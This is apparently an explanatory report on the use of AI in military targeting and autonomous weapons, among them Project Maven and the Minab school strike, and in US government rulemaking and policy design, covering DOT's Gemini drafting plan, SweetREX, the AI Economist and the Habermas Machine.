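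Machine learning entered this field much later. One of its most visible tests was a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s, held in August 2020 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, was trained by reinforcement learning and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The contest favoured the software. It received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors cannot supply, and it took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid in pilots' training.

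DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and test new control software. Learned programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, but DARPA did not publish the score. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but did not have to take over during the dogfights.

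These flights showed that engineers could keep a learned program within safety limits during violent manoeuvres and revise it quickly between flights. They are weak evidence about combat because the aircraft fired no weapons, both sides followed agreed rules, and most modern air fighting takes place at distances where the pilots never see each other.

The Air Force is applying some of this work to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics flew its prototype in August 2025, and Anduril flew its own in October. A pilot in a nearby fighter would give the aircraft a task, such as searching an area, and its software would work out how to fly it. The Air Force says a person will still decide whether to use lethal force.

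Small, cheap drones may test that separation sooner. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described a programme to field thousands of them by 2026. Officials insisted that people would always be in control. Experts told Bajak that faster data processing and direct communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially with large swarms.

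### How Maven proposes targets

Choosing a target on land takes more interpretation than recognising a missile. Analysts have to work out what a building is for, who is inside and whether an attack would be lawful. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help with the first part of this work by searching drone video for vehicles, buildings and other objects. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

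Palantir's Maven Smart System puts such detections on a shared map with information from other sources. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how the software identifies a potential target and moves it into a queue for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

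An object detector can be very accurate and still send reviewers mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 500 are military. If it finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces 475 correct detections and 995 false ones. Reviewers would have to reject about two out of three. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about 83% of the detections would be correct, but reviewers would get used to agreeing with the detector and might miss a larger share of the remaining 100 or so errors.

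Detectors handle images, while language models can read and summarise reports and answer an analyst's questions in ordinary words. This widens what the software can take in, because much intelligence is text. According to Lyngaas's sources, Anthropic's Claude helped to sift data and flag potential targets during the 2026 war with Iran. Language models also introduce a new risk, because a clear and confident summary of a ten-year-old record may not mention the record's age.

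Maven is an advisory system, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. However, the system affects how many proposals each person has to consider and what evidence they see first.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died. The Trump administration at first suggested that Iranian forces were responsible. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according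 to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed that walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years before the attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

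Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on anonymous officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. They said that an analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The order for an overwhelming first assault then shortened the time for checks. Maven helped staff prepare target lists in minutes, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts. No one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, which had lost staff, reviewed the site.

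US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets earlier. But it suggests they had little time to recheck old target files.

The officials also blamed over-reliance on AI, saying some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, the company added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies.

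There is no public evidence that an AI system chose the school or that a language model misdescribed it. The error in the database came from people and disconnected record-keeping, and staff could have made the same mistake with paper files. The narrower allegation about AI is that staff may have relied on a check that the software did not perform, while its speed helped them skip checks that people used to do. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) called this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Palantir's statement that the software did not malfunction could be true even if the officials' account is right.

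A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in strikes at Minab and Lamerd. Its report is not legally binding. A White House spokeswoman rejected the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, particularly what Maven displayed about the site and what its users thought they were seeing. In mid-October officials told reporters that the inquiry was continuing. But The Straits Times' sources said it had been nearly complete for months and that senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the November elections.

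### Whether an approval button proves control

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses disputed whether having humans make the decisions is enough. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not ensure control over the decision.

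In the Tornado case, a trained crew approved the launch, but nearly all their information came from the system that had made the mistake. Human control requires that reviewers have time to think, some evidence from another source, and freedom to refuse without penalty. Investigators can check for these by measuring how long reviewers spend on each proposal and how often they reject one, or by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The Pentagon has published no such figures for Maven.

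The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives a rare view of how the Pentagon checks its AI projects. The agency surveyed ten officials, each working on a different project. The projects included automatic target recognition and tools for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
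- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which call for testing, oversight and monitoring among other things.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The first result is also less alarming than it sounds, because a team that looks carefully should find risks. The third is more worrying, because a model can get worse as the enemy changes equipment or tactics, and the team may not notice without monitoring.

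Ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, finding gaps in three of the ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The survey shows that these gaps exist, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

The report's findings about the oversight office do not depend on the sample. The Pentagon had filled only three of the office's ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council defined duties, but had done neither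 by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's binding policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition.

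The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request new instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Operator-supervised defences such as Phalanx, which protect crewed ships or bases from sudden attacks, are exempt from that review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

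The directive does not ban weapons that fire without human approval, although many people believe it does. It also does not define the "appropriate" level of human judgement, which the US government has told other countries varies with the weapon and the situation. An officer could exercise that judgement by approving every shot, or by deciding once to send a weapon into an area where it will pick its own targets for an hour.

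The second gap concerns software like Maven. The directive governs weapon systems, and a program that recommends targets to people isn't obviously one, however strongly it influences what they attack. The senior review might therefore cover a drone that chooses among three vehicles but not a program that helps choose a thousand buildings. Lyngaas found the same gap in the law, which makes commanders responsible for strikes but sets no explicit limits on using AI to prepare them.

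Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI work, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited new threats and lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He also expected the policy to change more often. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited revision and notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

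### The "AI-first" strategy and disputes with suppliers

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy set new deadlines for AI projects and measures of their effect on military missions. In a speech that month, he said moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers intend. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon asked to raise spending on its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion, about 240 times as much.

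The strategy also changed what responsible AI means when the department buys software. The GAO reports that the department now wants models without supplier usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. This created a conflict with companies whose terms forbid some lawful uses.

Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic". Around the same time, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that OpenAI said preserved similar limits.

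The Pentagon mainly argues that elected governments and the laws of war should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic replies that current models are not reliable enough to fire weapons without people, whatever the law allows. Both arguments have force. The law has few rules on how reliable an AI model must be, so the developer's knowledge of its weaknesses matters. But a private contract is a poor substitute for public rules, because it can change with the next supplier. When Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employee protests, the project continued without it.

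A restriction on fully autonomous weapons would also not obviously have prevented the reported use of Claude in Iran, because people approved the strikes.

### Arguments for and against delegation

The military case for autonomous weapons is strongest when a person would decide too slowly. A crew can't approve each shot at a missile five seconds away. Autonomy also helps against jamming, because a remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link is useless unless its software can finish the task. Supporters add that autonomy keeps soldiers out of danger and lets one operator direct many vehicles, and they expect rivals to build such weapons anyway. None of this is evidence that a machine is better at telling a soldier from a civilian, although software doesn't get tired or frightened and might one day make fewer mistakes.

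The humanitarian case rests largely on two rules of war. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch cites both in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Software might learn distinction in some settings, but proportionality is harder because there is no agreed scale for weighing the destruction of a rocket launcher against harm to a family next door. Engineers would have to choose a numerical weight for that harm, as they do for a collision in ACAS X, and the weapon would then apply it in places they had never seen.

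Critics also worry about responsibility. The law holds a commander responsible for a strike, but it is hard to punish someone for a mistake they neither intended nor could have foreseen. Engineers, suppliers and the officers who approved the weapon could each blame the others.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan. In 2009, he authorised his men to fire because radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They shot at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped. He opposes letting AI decide when to fire, because ground combat is chaotic and full of deliberate deception, and a figure at a window could be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot.

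His story can also support the other side, since human judgement failed in it. He argues that judgement includes doubting what the sensors appear to show and answering for the result, and he thinks a machine can do neither. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. The Patriot shootings suggest caution even there, because the system confused jets with missiles although the sky over Iraq had few obstacles and no civilians.

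These cases best support delegating decisions to weapons like Phalanx, which face a narrow class of targets, protect a small area and have only seconds to act. The argument for delegation weakens as a weapon covers more ground, stays active longer or attacks people. It also gives little support to rushing decisions about fixed buildings such as schools, because somebody usually has time to check the target again unless the attacker has chosen to strike a thousand places on the first day.

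### UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of experts from member states is drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its draft describes systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and restricting the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

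In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating from the draft. But the group works by consensus, so a single country can block a new treaty. The group scheduled its final sessions under its current mandate for March and for late August to early September 2026, before a review conference of the existing treaty in November.

The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, offers another route. In December 2024 it backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it joined Russia among the few countries that opposed a similar resolution. A majority could negotiate a treaty without them, as other states did with landmines and cluster munitions, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out. Because the draft concerns weapons that act without a person, even a treaty that every country signed could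 leave software like Maven largely unaffected.

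## Government policy: AI in drafting rules and weighing options

Agencies usually take months or years to write a regulation, and officials in the United States have begun using large language models to shorten that work. These systems are formally advisory, because a rule takes effect only after an official signs it, but the official may be signing a long document that hardly anyone has checked.

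### Six steps in making a rule

Suppose a transport agency is thinking of requiring automatic brakes on heavy trucks. It has to go through six steps, and AI has played a different part in each.

1. **Finding a problem.** Staff notice that trucks keep running into stopped traffic. The US Food and Drug Administration used AI for this kind of work in 2016, when it searched reports of side effects for unknown links to particular drugs. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, gives this example. The software only advised.
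2. **Forecasting effects.** Economists estimate the costs of the brakes and the number of deaths they would prevent. The FAA's SMART software makes forecasts for daily traffic, but for regulations Skerry describes mainly proposals.
3. **Choosing aims.** Somebody has to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent a death. Officials have kept this step, although they can build their aims into the instructions they give a model.
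4. **Drafting.** Lawyers write the rule and a preamble, which explains it and may be far longer. The Department of Transportation plans to hand much of this to Google's Gemini.
5. **Consulting.** The public comments on the proposal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Again, the software advises.
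6. **Deciding.** The head of the agency signs the final rule. No US agency is known to have let software do this.

Forecasts and value judgments are easy to confuse because both end up as numbers, and a model that drafts a whole analysis presents both with the same confidence. Suppose a rule requiring safer brakes would cost $300 million a year, and the agency values preventing a death at $14 million. If the brakes would prevent 25 deaths a year, the benefit is $350 million and the rule passes. If they would prevent 20, the benefit is $280 million and it fails. Better data could settle whether the brakes would prevent 20 deaths or 25, but no amount of data can show that $14 million is the right value.

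### The plan to draft transport rules with Gemini

ProPublica revealed the Department of Transportation's plan in January 2026, using internal records and interviews with six employees. The department had demonstrated its version of Gemini to more than 100 staff the month before. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a proposed rule to public comment. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

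According to one person who attended, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Another recalled him calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". He was not very worried about invented facts, because he thought staff would catch them.

The department argues that the plan will speed up rule-writing. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January that Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to the meeting notes, he also said, "We want good enough," and "we're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

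Staff objected that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, so it had fewer people to check the drafts. One federal transport official told a conference that many see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that people would end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", which would be a step towards the gradual loss of state control that some writers fear.

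Nobody has published a test behind the 80% to 90% figure, and it isn't clear what it measures. If it is a share of the words, it could be true and still leave people with nearly all the difficult decisions. It also covers only the writing. If a rule takes 18 months and drafting takes three of them, automating 90% of the drafting would cut the total to a little over 15 months. The saving would be smaller if the draft needed more checking than usual.

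Experience in Congress suggests that checking AI drafts can take up the time they save. Congressional staff and lobbyists now write bills with chatbots and send them to the House's legislative lawyers, according to a Politico report relayed by The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*. A consultant said the lawyers spend longer correcting these drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. One typical mistake is to define "state" as one of the 50 states, which excludes the District of Columbia and Indian reservations from a federal programme. These accounts come from people who worked with the lawyers' office and aren't backed by measurements, but they describe correction time that the 20-minute claim leaves out.

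A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule. ProPublica did not name the rule, which was still unpublished in January. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out in a paper that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily find out what has happened to the FAA rule since January. Some federal technology officials doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed, and one called the plan "very much a marketing thing".

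The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May, adds a round of public comment for any rule that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year. It also requires the department to publish the material information it relies on, including complaints or a summary of them. Writing the first draft faster does little to shorten the added comment round or the work of publishing that information.

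### What administrative law demands of a draft

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, consider the comments and explain its final decision. People affected by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case on that test concerned the same department. In 1981 the department scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected manufacturers to install mostly automatic belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the department in *State Farm* in 1983, partly because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must therefore weigh the obvious alternatives and connect its decision to the evidence, whether it is writing a rule or repealing one.

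A language model can produce text that looks like such an explanation, but Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that this isn't enough. They object that models invent facts, tend to agree with the person prompting them and can lose track of long documents, and that these failings resemble the errors that courts already punish. Their second objection would apply even to a flawless draft, because the law requires the agency itself to deliberate. If officials adopt a model's reasons without examining them, those are not the reasons the agency acted.

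Ascher and Lewis also compare language models with the mathematical models that agencies have long used to predict pollution or costs. Courts expect an agency to explain such a model's assumptions and know its limits. By analogy, an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted a language model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the results.

They admit that they are criticizing an extreme case, in which officials approve everything without scrutiny. Officials have always signed documents written by junior staff or contractors, and courts rarely ask who wrote which paragraph. An AI-generated draft could probably survive a lawsuit if experts had checked its evidence, considered the alternatives and answered the important comments. A department that hopes to finish in 30 days would find that hard to do.

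The legal argument is weaker on enforcement. Courts presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise, and Dooling notes that AI-written text can pass undetected. A company would have to know that AI wrote a rule before it could challenge the rule on that basis. In October 2025 the legal group Student Defense sued to make the Department of Education disclose its use of AI in rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer comments.

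### How much checking is enough

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher proposes that agencies should not use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a model's description of one judgment by reading that judgment, but checking a claim that a rule is consistent with every relevant judgment would mean doing the research again.

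It is hard to check whether a model has missed important public comments. If an agency receives 10,000 comments and 300 raise points it must answer, a model that misses 2% of those 300 overlooks six, and a court could strike down the rule over one of them. A random sample of 500 comments has only about a 26% chance of including any of the six, so staff who check one would probably find no misses. Ascher suggests testing models on comments from past rules, where the agency's own analysis already exists. That would show the usual error rate but wouldn't find the six missing comments.

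People also use AI to write comments on proposed rules. Southern California's air quality authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to Skerry. An agency that counts such comments may mistake one organised campaign for broad public opposition, but if it ignores them, it may miss a good argument that someone used a chatbot to express.

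A related proposal is that agencies should know how their models were trained. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, argues that a model might rely on factors that the law forbids, such as racial stereotypes in its training data, without the agency noticing. The government usually buys AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods, which make it hard to demand training information from the supplier. Goodwin and Salem propose slower, negotiated contracts instead. Better information would help agencies choose what to test for, but it wouldn't explain why a model wrote a particular sentence. Courts already review human lawyers' work by looking at the reasons and the evidence, without inspecting the lawyers' education.

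### SweetREX and the search for rules to repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in early 2025, wanted to use AI to choose regulations to repeal. DOGE said in a presentation that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted", and gave agencies until 1 September 2025 to list the ones to repeal, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*.

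The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a version called SweetREX, named after its student developer, Christopher Sweet. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes how it was meant to work, based on documents obtained by the legal group Democracy Forward. The tool, which runs mainly on Gemini, reads each regulation and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers review the suggestions, and agency staff make the final decision. Later stages analyse public comments and email the user a draft of the final rule within minutes.

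The system is officially advisory, but the instructions HUD (2026) released made elimination "the default case". Staff who disagreed had to write their reasons in a spreadsheet, while those who agreed could leave it blank. The loan officer who has to argue against a finished offer is in a similar position. The criteria also favored elimination. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), SweetREX was set to look for rules that imposed costs on private companies or limited business innovation, among other things. Nearly every safety rule imposes costs on somebody, so a search for costs alone will flag good rules as well as bad ones.

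DOGE's estimates of the time saved are hard to believe. It claimed in a presentation that staff needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments and that SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours. The 36-hour figure allows 1.3 seconds per comment, too short to read even one sentence carefully. Many comments in a mass campaign are identical, which saves some reading, but a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviews often took weeks for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. The wider DOGE proposal allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated repeal, according to Ascher and Lewis.

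It isn't clear whether SweetREX has changed any rule. Goodwin and Salem write that DOGE had used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and that SweetREX reportedly wrote all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they did not show whether HUD had repealed anything because of the tool. Ascher and Lewis noted in early 2026 that the large number of repeals DOGE expected had not happened.

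Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes a reasonable case for a more modest tool, one that would search the federal code for duplication and for rules that depart from the laws they rest on. No person can read the whole code, and an official can check a suspected duplicate by comparing two passages. The foundation also warns that a court might strike down a final rule over even a small mistake, because an agency can't easily correct its reasoning after publication.

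A court has already ruled on a cruder version of the same method. In 2025 two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of National Endowment for the Humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the 1873 Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans, because the event affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the labels and ended more than 1,400 grants, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026).

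The government told the court that the chatbot had only provided context. In May 2026 the court rejected that argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own and found the grant terminations unconstitutional. Because the case concerned grants, it doesn't decide what the Administrative Procedure Act requires of a regulation. But the saved prompts made it unusually easy to prove why the government had acted, which is a good reason to require agencies to keep their prompts.

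### How the AI Economist learns a tax schedule

Gemini and SweetREX produce text and recommendations for aims that officials have already chosen. The AI Economist, a research system from the software company Salesforce, searches for the policy itself. Stephan Zheng and colleagues described it in *The AI Economist* (2022). It uses reinforcement learning at two levels, with simulated workers learning how to earn a living while a simulated government learns how to tax them:

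1. Workers move around a small grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others. Each learns to maximise the value it gets from coins minus the effort of working.
2. At the start of each tax year, the government sets a tax rate for each income bracket. It collects the tax at the end of the year and shares it equally among the workers.
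3. The workers adapt. If high earners face steep taxes, they may build fewer houses.
4. The government receives a score for the result and adjusts its rates. The cycle repeats over a very large number of simulated years.

In the main experiments the score was equality multiplied by productivity:

score = (1 − G × N / (N − 1)) × total income

Here N is the number of workers, and G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income. With two workers who have 90 and 10 coins, the score is 20. If a tax leaves them with 60 and 30, the total falls to 90 but the score rises to 60, so the government prefers the poorer but more equal economy.

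The formula contains a stronger value judgement than it seems to. With four workers, the score is 2 times the poorest worker's income, plus 4/3 times the second poorest's, plus 2/3 times the third poorest's. The richest worker's income has a weight of zero, so giving that worker an extra coin doesn't change the score. The researchers chose this objective, and the system optimized for it. They also tried a second objective that added up the workers' well-being and gave more weight to the poor.

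Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with a free market, a version of the US federal schedule and Emmanuel Saez's formula, which sets rates according to how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. The AI Economist scored about 16% higher than the Saez formula. In a simpler economy where theory gives the exact best tax, it found that same tax, which suggests that the method works as intended. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, but the learned schedule still scored highest.

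The 16% advantage over the Saez formula shrank when people replaced the simulated workers. In experiments with paid online participants, an AI-designed schedule did about as well as the formula on equality and productivity, which is respectable for a policy trained without any human data.

Real tax policy is also much harder than the simulation, which had at most ten workers and no companies, families, schools or foreign countries to move to. A finance ministry could use such a system to find loopholes in a tax law before it passes. Adopting the system's tax rates directly would be reckless, because any error in how the simulated workers respond would make the rates wrong too.

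### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

The AI Economist needs somebody to choose its aim. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, helps groups of people look for a position they share. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that fair discussion can lead people to agreement. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

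1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms included.
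6. The members choose between the revised statements.

The voting rule matters because the statement with the most first choices may not be the one most people can accept. Suppose that, of five people, two prefer "lower the voting age", two prefer "keep it at 18" and one prefers "try 16 in local elections first". If the local trial is the other four people's second choice, it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, although it has the fewest first choices. The Habermas Machine compares statements in pairs like this.

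Tessler and colleagues asked human mediators to write statements from the same opinions the machine had used. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to dissenters' criticisms rather than just repeating the majority view. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

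A 56% preference is a small advantage, and the human mediators were other participants, whom the researchers paid extra for good statements. Professional mediators might have done better, and they can ask questions or calm an argument, which the machine can't. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a well-written statement of it. People can also endorse a statement because it is vague. "The government should do more to help young people take part in politics" might please all five members of the group and still leave the voting age undecided.

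For these reasons, the Habermas Machine is better suited to consultation than to making decisions. An agency could use it to learn which version of a truck-brake rule drivers, hauliers and crash victims would accept, as long as it also published the remaining objections. Participants in the experiment had nothing at stake, and their statements did not bind anyone. If the result became law, people might bargain harder or write misleading opinions to shift the statement in their favour.

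### Albania's AI "minister" and the Emirati plan

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister in charge of public procurement. He said it would make government contracts "100% free of corruption". Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website.

Diella has the title of minister, but Albania's constitution does not provide for ministers who aren't people, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. Rama said decisions on contracts would move to Diella step by step. Reuters noted at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight there would be, and the government does not appear to have since published a record of contracts Diella has awarded. Software could make bribery harder by applying the same criteria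 to every bid, but people still write the criteria. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors were investigating alleged tender-rigging by leaders of the state agency that developed Diella.

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office is meant to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services, so that AI can track how laws affect people and suggest changes. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said this would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. The Financial Times called the plan a world first and reported researchers' concerns about reliability and bias.

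The AI is meant to be advisory: it would propose amendments, and human authorities would still enact the laws. The 70% figure is a target, and the government does not appear to have published a list of laws the system helped change or a comparison of how long they took with and without it. The Emirates have no elected parliament with full lawmaking powers and no close equivalent of the lawsuits that American agencies face, so they could adopt such proposals faster than the United States. That also leaves fewer people in a position to catch a bad suggestion before it becomes law.

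## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the cases by how much people can do about a decision and how anyone would find out it was wrong. "Time to object" is how long people have to stop or change a decision before it takes effect.

| Case | Decision | Delegation | Time to object | When an error shows | Who bears it | Testing required before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
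| Airliner autopilot | Control movements | Supervision | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Everyone on board, including the pilots | Certification against set failure rates |
| Garmin Autoland | Airport, route and landing | Acts alone, but a pilot can disconnect it | Minutes | By touchdown | Everyone on board | Certification, to a lower standard than Category III |
| Collision avoidance | Climb or descend | Advice that pilots have orders to follow | 20 to 40 seconds | Under a minute | People in both aircraft | Published standard, simulations and flight tests |
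| SMART | Delays and reroutes | Approval | Minutes to days | Hours | Passengers, airlines and controllers | No published standard |
| Adaptive traffic signals | Which road gets a green light | Acts alone | None | Minutes | Road users | Varies by city |
| Driverless taxi | Steering, speed and path | Acts alone | None in practice | Seconds after a crash, otherwise often weeks | Passengers and other road users | Permits in some states, including California |
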